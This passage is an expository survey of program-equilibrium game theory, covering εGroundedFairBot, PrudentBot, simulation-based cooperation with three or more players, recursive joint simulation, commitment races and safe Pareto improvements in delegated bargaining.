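Arithmetic has no instruction for drawing a random number, so the proof needs a way to represent chance. Oesterheld treats the program as a deterministic one that receives an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are all 0. The proof then has to cover only two cases: strings that begin with 000 and strings that don't.

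PrudentBot needs the adjustment because its second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. εGroundedFairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold the programmer chooses. εGroundedFairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it passes if θ is at most 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, but one with θ = 0.95 defects and gets 1.3, while εGroundedFairBot gets 0.9.

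A lower θ makes PrudentBot compatible with more programs but also more lenient towards those that cooperate with defectors. At θ = 0, every program passes the second test, so PrudentBot becomes FairBot.

If ε is at most 2/3 and θ is at most 1 − ε, any pair of the four programs is a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. No reply to any of the four earns more than 3, so neither player can gain by switching. CliqueBot defects against all four, the proof-based programs defect against it, and εGroundedFairBot cooperates with it only with probability ε.

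### Tournaments

In 2018 Oesterheld described a test of the program in *Testing εGroundedFairBot in a Transparent Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament*, which includes a version, written in a dialect of Lisp, that uses a quine to obtain its own code. A program's score in a tournament depends heavily on who else enters. In an earlier contest on LessWrong, for example, 21 entrants submitted programs in Scheme, another dialect of Lisp, and each program played every other. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers ignored their opponents' code and acted at random.

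Luck played a large part in this. selbram, in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies*, reports running the whole tournament another 100 times, after which the three random programs dropped to third, sixth and seventh place:

| Entry | What it does | Original score | Mean of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defects with probability 80% | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defects with probability 50% | 38 | 32.03 |
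| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defects with probability 50% | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Simulates the opponent and copies it, after an extra check | 34 | 36.15 |
| Quinn | Cooperates with CooperateBots; otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | 24 | 26.12 |

Entrants used the name "MimicBot" for programs like selbram's, and one participant in the discussion mentioned a "mimicbot with small epsilon", which suggests that people there already knew of something close to εGroundedFairBot. selbram added the extra check so that the program would defect against CooperateBots, random programs and others that did not seriously simulate their opponents, but in the original tournament it defected against everyone. selbram had expected more MimicBots to enter, and therefore more mutual cooperation.

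εGroundedFairBot would have had similar difficulties in such a field. With ε = 0.1 and the payoffs used here, it cooperates 55% of the time with a program that cooperates at random half the time, and earns 1.95, while DefectBot earns 2.5. Against a CooperateBot it earns 3 and DefectBot earns 4. Four of the 21 entries acted at random and three always cooperated. Copying an opponent beats defecting only if enough of the other programs reward cooperation.

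selbram also noticed that simulation can mislead when the opponent is random, because the opponent may cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. This makes single games unpredictable, but it does not affect the equilibrium, which depends only on average payoffs.

### Cooperating with CooperateBot

Like FairBot, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and forgoes the extra point it could get by defecting. Filan found this sad and pointed out that most things in the world are not agents, much as Barasz and colleagues did with their example of the virus. Oesterheld agreed about inanimate objects, but replied that someone who understands program games may have a reason for submitting a CooperateBot.

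One possible reason is a scheme in which the player randomises instead of the program. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level is a program that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with the level below. The player submits level n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. An opponent that defects only against level 0 gains one point against level 0 but loses three against level 1, which defects in response. The average change is ε − 3ε(1 − ε), which is a loss whenever ε is below 2/3. The threshold is the same as before because the player randomises across many programs in the way that εGroundedFairBot randomises within one.

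Oesterheld conceded that exploiting CooperateBots is better in an ordinary tournament. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries in such contests fundamentally don't work, and that very few use a scheme like this one. He noted that tit for tat also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, yet people still consider it a reasonable strategy against a thoughtful opponent.

This behaviour is hard to fix because εGroundedFairBot would have to determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if εGroundedFairBot defected. A player in a repeated game can test this by defecting in, say, round 20. In a program game, simulating the opponent with εGroundedFairBot's text as input only shows how it plays against εGroundedFairBot, while using DefectBot's text, which amounts to PrudentBot's test, shows how it plays against a different program. A programmer could add a rule to defect against anything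 that never looks at its opponent's code, but Oesterheld considers such rules tricks rather than solutions. The question would have a clearer meaning if programs could run each other but not read each other's code, because a program could then replace every call the opponent makes to it with a fixed action and see how the opponent responds.

### Predictable draws, stalling and disguise

The equilibrium argument depends on each call drawing a new random number. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. If every simulated copy restarted from the same seed, every call would draw the same number, and two copies would either stop immediately or never stop.

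The opponent must also be unable to predict the draws. Otherwise it could defect when Player 1's program is about to cooperate outright, and cooperate the rest of the time. It would earn 4 with probability ε and 3 otherwise, or 3.1 on average at ε = 0.1. The formal model excludes this by giving each program its own independent random numbers. In practice a programmer could approximate this with a private, unpredictable source of randomness, but publishing the seed along with the code would let the opponent make this small gain and so break the equilibrium.

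Simulation also requires the opponent to halt. A program that never halts keeps εGroundedFairBot simulating forever with probability 1 − ε. If the rules count a program that does not halt as defecting, the looping program gets 1 + 3ε, the same as DefectBot. Time limits can also let slow programs exploit simulation. Quinn's entry waited nine seconds so that any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. A program that timed out scored 0, while its opponent still got 1 if it defected. Several entrants used timers to stop slow simulations and defect. A timer can make even cooperators defect, because it can cut off a long chain of calls. If the limit leaves room for 50 calls, this happens in about 0.5% of runs at ε = 0.1, but in about 60% at ε = 0.01.

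Finally, an opponent that could tell simulation from reality could cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 4 every time. Even if it sometimes mistook a simulation for the real game, it could still do better than by cooperating. At ε = 0.1, a program that always defects in the real game beats the cooperative payoff of 3 on average if it cooperates in more than 63% of its simulations.

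Within the model, the opponent cannot tell whether it is being simulated or run for real, because its program receives εGroundedFairBot's text as input in both cases. Cooper and colleagues make this point about a later version of the program. They compare the situation to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, so players never know whether they are in the last round.

Programs running on real computers have more clues that they are being simulated. Quinn's program included a timing test to catch opponents that removed its nine-second wait before simulating it. Another entrant described exploiting changes in the size of the code. After the contest, one participant in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* proposed banning timing, threads, most libraries and any inspection of the call stack, the computer's record of which program has called which. Such rules bring the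 tournament closer to the model, but an organiser must be able to enforce them on every program. Without one, εGroundedFairBot would have to run its opponent in an environment that hides these clues.

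## Simulating programs with three or more players

εGroundedFairBot halts because each call makes at most one further call. A player with two opponents has reason to watch both, and the obvious extension is a program that acts at once with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of them. Cooper and colleagues show why this fails. Each call makes 2(1 − ε) further calls on average, those calls make 4(1 − ε)² more, and so on. If ε is at most 1/2, these numbers never shrink, so the expected number of calls is infinite.

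For smaller ε, the process may not end at all. Let *h* be the probability that a call eventually halts. It halts if it acts at once, or if it simulates both opponents and both simulations halt, so

*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). When ε is below 1/2, the smaller solution is the probability that a run halts, which is only 1/9 at ε = 0.1. With an ε above 1/2, runs would halt with probability 1, but such an ε is too large to deter defection in the games below.

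### Simulating one opponent at random

A program can limit the number of calls by simulating one randomly chosen opponent. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives every player 1 point and each defector keeps 2 points instead. Each player gets 3 points if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 4.

Suppose Players 2 and 3 cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise copy a random opponent, while Player 1 defects with probability *q*. Let *p* be the probability that Player 2 defects, which by symmetry is also Player 3's. Each of them simulates Player 1 with probability (1 − ε)/2 and the other copier equally often, so

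*p* = (*q* + *p*)(1 − ε)/2, which gives *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

Player 1 gains *q* points by defecting and loses 2*p*. The change does not pay if ε is at most 1/3.

Here it doesn't matter who defected first, because the punishment affects everyone. Cooper and colleagues also describe a game where it does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing or move 3 points between Players 2 and 3, in either direction. If Players 2 and 3 cooperate and Player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

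Player 2 gains 5 points by defecting. Player 3 can take away 3 of those points by defecting too, and Player 1 can take away another 3 with a transfer, so deterring Player 2 requires both. But if Player 1 simulates only Player 3 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether Player 3 defected unprovoked or is punishing Player 2. If Player 3 is punishing Player 2, a transfer away from Player 3 would reward Player 2.

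Suppose Player 1 simulates each opponent half the time and always penalises the one it saw defecting. If Player 2 defects and Player 3 always retaliates, Player 1 transfers points from Player 2 to Player 3 as often as from Player 3 to Player 2, so the transfers cancel out on average. Player 2 then loses only 3 points and comes out 2 ahead. To deter Player 2, Player 1's probability of simulating Player 2 would have to exceed its probability of simulating Player 3 by at least 2/3. Deterring Player 3 requires the same difference in the opposite direction, so Player 1 cannot deter both.

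### Choosing the time step first

Cooper and colleagues' solution is a new version of εGroundedπBot, the program that responds to simulated actions according to a policy π. The old version makes a new random draw at each call. The new one receives a whole sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as an input, and passes a shortened sequence to each program it simulates:

```
correlated επBot(opponents, sequence):
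    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    for t = 1 to T:
        shorter = sequence without its first T + 1 − t numbers
        record[t] = actions of all players' programs, run on shorter
    return π's response to record
```

Let ε be 0.1 and let the sequence begin 0.42, 0.77, 0.31, 0.03. A run goes like this:

1. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so *T* is 3. The program acts as if it were in round 4 of a repeated game, which Cooper and colleagues call its time step.
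2. It drops the first three numbers and runs every player's program, including its own, on the rest. This shorter sequence begins with 0.03, so all the simulated programs are on time step 1 and act without simulating anyone.
3. It drops only the first two numbers and runs them all again. The sequence now begins 0.31, 0.03, which puts them on time step 2.
4. It drops only the first number, which puts them on time step 3.
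5. It passes the record of all three steps to π, which chooses the action.

At each time step, a program simulates others only at earlier steps, so every chain of calls ends at step 1. The calls still end with probability 1 if the players choose different values of ε, as long as every value is above 0. A simulated program cannot determine how many numbers the caller removed, so it cannot determine whether it is being simulated.

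The policy now receives the whole history of every player. This allows strategies such as grim trigger, which the two-player program could not imitate, and Player 1 in the transfer game can look up who defected first.

### Storing results

The program halts, but as written it repeats the same simulations many times. With three players, a program with *T* earlier steps sets off 4^*T* runs, counting its own. For *T* = 10 this is more than a million runs but only 30 distinct simulations, one for each of the three programs at each of the ten steps. Each extra step multiplies the number of runs by 4 but is only slightly less likely than the one before, so the expected running time is infinite for small ε.

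Memoisation solves this problem. The computer stores the result of each simulation and reuses it whenever a program calls the same simulation again. This is safe because a program always gives the same output on the same inputs. At ε = 0.1, three players then need 27 simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time becomes polynomial in 1/ε, provided the policies run in time polynomial in the length of the record.

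### A folk theorem with shared randomness

In the correlated version of the program, all players' programs receive the same random sequence. If they also use the same ε, they are all on the same time step, like players in the same round of a repeated game. Their expected payoffs equal the average payoffs in a repeated game where everyone sees a shared random signal and the game ends with probability ε after each round.

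This link gives a folk theorem for any number of players. The theorem covers any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions and that give each player strictly more than their minimax payoff. Correlated εGroundedπBots reach these payoffs in a program equilibrium if ε is small enough. The policies follow a fixed pattern of actions and hold the first player who departs from it to their minimax payoff from then on.

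The theorem covers the kind of lottery that Kalai and colleagues needed for fight-or-relinquish. Player 1's program could fight on odd time steps and Player 2's on even ones. Both real programs are on the same step, so exactly one of them fights. At ε = 0.1, odd steps are slightly more likely, and the players get about 5.26 and 4.74. If ε is small enough, a different pattern can make the split exactly equal.

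Players can also create the shared sequence themselves by each putting a random seed in their program and combining the seeds, as in the jointly controlled lottery. But a finite seed can produce only finitely many sequences, so the time step has a maximum possible value. A program that detected it was on that step could defect safely, because no later program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long seeds make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question for future work.

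### Hiding private random numbers

Each program also has a private random sequence, which the simplified code above leaves out. When Player 1's program simulates the others, it does not have the private numbers that Players 2 and 3 will use in the real game. If it supplied its own numbers to both simulated programs, their actions could become correlated in a way that the real actions are not. Players 1 and 2 could also end up with different records of what happened.

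The simulating program therefore hides any action that might depend on private numbers. If a simulated program reads a private number, the simulating program records a special mark in place of the simulated program's action. The test is only whether the program reads the number, because no general method can decide whether the action depends on it. This keeps everyone's record the same.

If the mark only hid a program's action, a program could read a private number to conceal its defection. The equilibrium policies therefore treat the mark itself as a deviation and punish it. Players already carrying out a punishment may still randomise privately, because the record shows that someone else deviated first.

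### Three pirates

Cooper and colleagues test the role of shared randomness in a game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect by running off with the gold, or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14, and if more than one pirate defects, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. Everyone else gets 0. One lawyer cannot stop a defector, but two can enforce an equal split, which leaves every pirate with 9 after the lawyers' fees.

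| Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 10, 10, 10 |
| Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Cooperates | 14, 0, 0 |
| Defects | Hires a lawyer | Hires a lawyer | 9, 9, 9 |
| Defects | Defects | Defects | 14, 14, 0 |

With shared randomness, the pirates can get 10 each. Each submits a program that cooperates if the record shows only cooperation and otherwise hires a lawyer. Suppose Pirate 1 switches to a program that first defects on time step *t*. If the real programs are on that step, the record still shows only cooperation, so the others cooperate and Pirate 1 gains 4. If they are on a later step, both of the others hire lawyers, and Pirate 1 loses at least 1.

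The real step is *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1) and later than *t* with probability (1 − ε)^*t*. A later step is therefore (1 − ε)/ε times as likely, and defecting does not pay if

4 − (1 − ε)/ε ≤ 0,

that is, if ε is at most 1/5.

### The pirates without shared randomness

In the uncorrelated version, each program receives its own independent sequence of random numbers. It chooses a time step and simulates the others as before, and the calls still end. But the three real programs are usually on different steps and base their simulations on different random numbers.

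Pirate 1 can exploit this with a program that finds the first number below ε in its sequence and defects if the next number is below 3/4. Otherwise it cooperates. When another pirate's program shortens its sequence, it never removes that next number. So with probability 3/4 the other program sees Pirate 1 defect on every earlier step, and otherwise it sees no defections. Pirate 1's real program makes the same test on a different sequence, so whether it defects is independent of what the others have seen.

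Suppose the others respond to a defection by hiring lawyers. Each does so with probability at most 3/4, so there are two lawyers with probability at most 9/16. In the remaining cases Pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, which averages 13. The total is at least

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × 13 = 10¾.

If the others respond by defecting instead, Pirate 1 gets 14 with probability 3/4, and gets 10 when all three cooperate, which has a probability of at least 1/64. That comes to at least

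(3/4) × 14 + (1/64) × 10 = 10 21/32.

Mixing the two responses does no better. Pirate 1 therefore gets more than 10 whatever the others do, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

The formulas behind these figures also apply to other probabilities of defecting. This table gives Pirate 1's payoff when the others detect the deviation as often as they possibly can:

| Probability that Pirate 1 defects | If the others respond with lawyers | If the others respond by defecting |
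|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 0.5 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 0.75 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Defecting is the better punishment for an occasional defector, who loses everything if punished while cooperating. It does not work against a constant defector, whom only two lawyers can punish. If Pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, he defects too often for the first punishment to work, and the other two players do not both catch him often enough for the second to work.

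The general problem is that a program can deviate with probability *q* while each opponent sees a deviation with probability at most *q*, independently of whether it really happens. With a shared sequence, this trick fails because Pirate 1 really defects exactly when the others see it defect, unless they are all on step 1. At ε = 0.1, Pirate 1 would earn 9.625 on average against programs that respond with lawyers. Tennenholtz's program avoids the problem by comparing texts.

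### When payoffs add up

Independent detection is harmless if it doesn't matter whether punishments coincide. It doesn't matter when payoffs are additively separable, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of amounts that each depend on only one player's action. For such games, Cooper and colleagues prove that uncorrelated εGroundedπBots can reach any payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem that are strictly above the minimax payoffs.

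The transfer game has this form. Player 1's program does nothing until someone defects, and then takes points from whoever defected first. The programs of Players 2 and 3 cooperate until someone defects, and then defect. If Player 2 defects with probability *q*, the gain is 5*q* points. Each of the others looks at earlier steps with probability 1 − ε, so each detects the defection with probability at least *q*(1 − ε) and then costs Player 2 three points. The net gain is at most

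5*q* − 6*q*(1 − ε) = *q*(6ε − 1),

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.1, Player 2 loses at least 0.4*q* points by defecting.

The payoffs in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 + 3*q* − *p*, are also additively separable. The new program can therefore enforce the uneven agreement with payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5, which the original εGroundedπBot could not. Player 1's program can alternate between cooperating and defecting across time steps, with small adjustments to make the average exact. Player 2's program has the planned action for each step, so it can distinguish a planned defection from a deviation.

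### What simulation cannot do

More elaborate simulation can sometimes succeed where the uncorrelated program fails. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. If Player 1 sends and Player 2 returns, Player 1 ends up with $4 and Player 2 with $2.

If Player 2 is greedy with probability *q* and Player 1 checks with one simulation, Player 2 gets (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*). This is $2.25 at *q* = 1/4, so a little greed pays. But suppose Player 2 submits a program that simply returns the $4, and Player 1's program simulates it twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it is fair both times. A greedy replacement for Player 2's program now earns

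(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³,

which is never more than $2. Repeated sampling is easy here because Player 2's program makes no calls of its own. When both programs simulate, they must take all their samples from earlier time steps to be sure of halting.

No such improvement works for the pirates. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that use the others' code only by running it. These programs may run it only against the submitted programs or other programs that follow the same rule. Otherwise a program could learn about its opponent's text by having the opponent simulate a program that compares texts. Cooper and colleagues also require the programs to still halt if one player switches to a different program that halts, so nobody can punish a deviation by looping forever.

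Every such program has something like a time step, namely the depth of its longest chain of simulations. If a player deviates only from some step onwards, the others can notice only when they are on a later step. For the pirates, this leads to a contradiction:

1. Let *t* be the last step such that Pirate 1 is on step *t* or later with probability at least 3/4. Pirate 1 switches to a program that defects from step *t* onwards.
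2. If the others punish this by defecting, Pirate 1 still gets at least (3/4) × 14 = 10.5. They must therefore use lawyers.
3. Write *P* for the probability that Pirate 1 defects and *Q* for the probability that Pirate 2 notices. Even if Pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, Pirate 1 gains 4*P*(1 − *Q*) − *Q*. Preventing a gain requires *Q* to be at least 4*P*/(4*P* + 1), which is at least 3/4.
4. Pirate 2 must therefore be on step *t* + 1 or later with probability at least 3/4. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, Pirate 1 must be on step *t* + 2 or later with probability at least 3/4.
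5. But *t* was the last step for which this was true of Pirate 1.

Without shared randomness, then, simulation cannot reach 10 each, although Tennenholtz's theorem includes this outcome. Programs that ignore the exact text of the other programs therefore support a smaller set of equilibria.

Nobody has yet determined exactly which payoffs can still be achieved in equilibrium. The argument gives conditions that every equilibrium must meet, but some outcomes that meet them may not be achievable by any programs. Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that takes several samples per step and allows players to have different distributions over time steps. Allowing different distributions can change which outcomes meet the conditions. In a game between a government and 99 taxpayers, for example, democracy with full payment of taxes fails the conditions if each program stops at every step with a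 fixed probability. It meets them if the government usually acts without simulating anyone and the citizens usually look back one step. It is still a conjecture that the sketched program reaches such outcomes.

### One simulation for everyone

A central device can replace the programs' separate simulations. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) analyses a version in which the device simulates all the players together and shows them the result before they act, and the players never read each other's code.

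A single simulation is not enough to support cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because if the simulated players have no device of their own, anyone who sees a simulation knows they are in the real game and defects. Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated players the same device, which refuses each request with a small probability, such as 1%. As with εGroundedπBot, the simulations correspond to the rounds of a repeated game, starting with the deepest. A player who has just watched several nested simulations should assign only a 1% probability to being in the real game, so it makes sense to cooperate for the sake of the next level up.

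Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, so a folk theorem holds for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues describe their correlated programs as roughly a decentralised version of this arrangement, with the shared sequence replacing the common simulation. The result fails for the Prisoner's Dilemma if the number of simulations has a fixed limit, just as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

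Someone has to run the device. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors, Alice and Bob, who each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Both authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf, and each sends her a program that reads the simulated donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the nested simulations and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. Cryptographic methods might let the players do without her.

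The programs in this example see only a list of numbers, so they cannot tell simulation from reality, assuming Cecile's computer is secure. If they had to make the payments themselves through their owners' online bank accounts, she would need a convincing copy of the bank's systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty of simulation to rise sharply the more contact the programs have with the outside world.

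Like other folk theorems, the one from Kovarik and colleagues allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. For example, one player could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues reply that players have to choose to take part, and would do so only if they expected to do better than in the ordinary game. That protects everyone against outcomes worse than the ordinary game, but players must still bargain over which of the other outcomes they get.

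## Renegotiation programs: repairing failed bargains

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the difficulty is making cooperation safe. A bargaining problem has several efficient outcomes, and the players disagree about which is best. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use the Scheduling Game as their example. Two people want to meet, and each leaves the choice of time to an AI assistant:

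| | Player 2: Slot 1 | Player 2: Slot 2 | Player 2: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same slot. Player 1 prefers Slot 1 and Player 2 prefers Slot 2. Slot 3 is inefficient because moving the meeting to Slot 1 would help Player 1 without hurting Player 2, but both players would rather meet in Slot 3 than not at all. A program like CliqueBot can make any of the three meetings an equilibrium, but the players still have to settle on one.

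### How two sensible programs miss each other

Suppose Player 1 thinks Player 2 will submit either a stubborn program or a flexible one. The stubborn program is "always Slot 2". The flexible program chooses Slot 1 if the opponent's text is exactly "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. Player 2 might reasonably submit the flexible program, because it gets Slot 2 against any opponent that gives way and avoids a mismatch with "always Slot 1".

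If Player 1 expects the flexible program with probability *r*, "always Slot 1" earns 3*r* on average. No other text earns more than 1, because both of Player 2's programs choose Slot 2 against it. Player 1 should therefore submit "always Slot 1" if *r* is above 1/3. If Player 2 has the corresponding beliefs about Player 1, Player 2 submits "always Slot 2", so the assistants choose different slots and both players get 0. Two flexible programs would also choose different slots, because each gives way only to the other player's "always" text.

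The failed meeting is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could get 1 by switching to the other's slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore use subjective equilibrium, a concept from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, in which each player's program only has to be the best choice given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong.

This requirement is weak. The right beliefs can justify many programs, so finding a program in some subjective equilibrium would prove little. DiGiovanni and colleagues aim for a stronger result. They describe a type of program and show that a player does at least as well with it under any beliefs that meet certain conditions.

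### The race to commit

If Player 1 could publish "always Slot 1" before Player 2 chose anything, Player 2's best reply would be Slot 1. Bastianello and Ismail trace the idea that a bargainer can gain from an irreversible commitment back at least to Thomas Schelling in 1956. But Player 2 can gain in the same way, so each player wants to commit first.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes a danger for agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives way to a commitment that already exists, even one made out of malice, and this rewards whoever made it. Agents that see this want to commit as soon as possible, which can be disastrous if they commit too soon.

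DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. Because checking what the other has done takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

When programs are submitted simultaneously, no player can gain by committing first, but a player can still gain by submitting a program that never changes its demand. "Always Slot 1" wins a concession from a flexible program because the flexible program can read its code. Readable code makes the problem worse in this respect, but it also makes a remedy possible, because a program can keep its demand fixed and still specify what should happen if the other program does the same.

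Under the simplest such clause, a program would demand 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni points out that an agent may refuse to add this clause, fearing that opponents who read it will demand more. A better clause has to reduce the harm from incompatible commitments without changing who gets what when commitments are compatible.

### Fighting without an army

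A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) changes all the players' strategies in a way that leaves nobody worse off, whatever the original strategies were. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the territory as war would. Both would avoid the losses from fighting.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced SPIs for players who leave their decisions to representatives. In their Demand Game, the countries of Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can either raise an army or rely on its leader alone:

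| | Demand with army | Refrain with army | Demand with leader | Refrain with leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand with army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain with army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand with leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain with leader** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both options with an army strictly dominate both options without one. That leaves the four cells at the top left, where the countries go to war if both make demands. Each country hands the decision to a commission of experts whose judgement it trusts but cannot predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the countries can't or won't even assign probabilities to what the commissions will do. The countries therefore can't work out what they would get on average by default, or which fixed compromise would be better for both.

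They can still improve on the default. Both countries tell their commissions to raise no army and to choose only whether the leader should demand or refrain. They also tell the commissions, or pay them, to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then play this game:

| | Demand with leader | Refrain with leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand with leader** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
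| **Refrain with leader** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the four cells with armies. If the commissions play both games in the same way, they will demand with a leader exactly when they would have demanded with an army. Neither country can then end up worse off. If at most one side demands, the countries get what they would have got before. If both demand, each country gets 1, although its commission acts as if the payoff were −3.

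The false payoffs are essential because they keep a clash as unattractive as war, which leaves the bargaining unchanged. If the commissions used the true payoffs, demanding would earn 1 against a demand and 2 against restraint, while refraining would earn 0 and 1. Both commissions would always demand, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert unopposed would then get 1 instead of 2.

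Suppose the commissions would have played the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, in which each demands with probability 1/4. War would then break out one time in 16, and each country would get 0.75 on average. The new instructions raise this average to 1. The countries don't know these probabilities, but the SPI doesn't depend on them.

### What the delegates must do, and what keeps them to it

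The argument depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action from the game does not change what they do. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions or the scale of the payoffs. To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that all representatives own a book with one page for each type of game. A representative crosses out the dominated actions, looks up the matching page and takes the action listed there.

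One could object that names do matter, since people often coordinate on an option because it stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that such context would have to be added to the model as information, and that the assumption might then no longer apply.

Each country must also make its instructions depend on the other's, because a country with an army gets 5 against an unarmed opponent. Oesterheld and Conitzer express this as a program that plays the new game if the opponent's program is analogous, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. A country that submits any other program against it gets at most 0. They prove that for any SPI, some program equilibrium produces its outcome, provided the default outcome gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

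Some SPIs require only one player to change anything. DiGiovanni describes one example, the surrogate goal. An agent that expects threats designs its successor to care about some new goal slightly more than the original one, and to concede no more often than before. Threats then shift to the new goal, and if someone carries one out, the agent's original goal does not suffer.

### Bargaining with tokens

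The Demand Game contains a harmless copy of the conflict, in which leaders stand in for armies, but many games have no such copy. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games. They also describe a more flexible arrangement, in which the representatives choose meaningless tokens and an agreed table translates each pair of tokens into a real outcome or a lottery over outcomes.

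Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, develop the token idea with commitments that others can check after the event. The players bind themselves to act in the original game as the tokens prescribe, so the tokens have real consequences and nobody needs to give a representative false payoffs. A further paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), allows the players to pay each other as well. Its first example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and two players who dare will crash:

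| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects to get 5. No outcome is worth more than 8 points in total, so no fixed deal can satisfy both. Player 2 would never concede voluntarily, because swerving is always better, but the 8 points that conceding produces are useful for payments. The players agree to choose tokens named after daring and swerving, with these consequences:

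| Tokens (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs with tokens | What the players then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 dares, Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes, Player 1 pays 4 |

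Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling doesn't change the players' incentives, so someone who would have dared in Chicken should choose the token for daring. Nobody does worse, and every outcome is better for at least one player. The players deliberately keep some risk of a crash, because without it daring would be more attractive than in the original game, and they could no longer expect the tokens to match what they would have done.

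Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games. Payments produced SPIs much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. The players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. With such contracts, an SPI exists in almost every game where the players' payoffs do not always add up to the same total.

These guarantees compare an SPI only with the default. Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification, which DiGiovanni summarises. A player such as Aliceland might prefer the new instructions to the old ones but prefer some third set to both. The token games also require the players to sign a joint agreement before they play.

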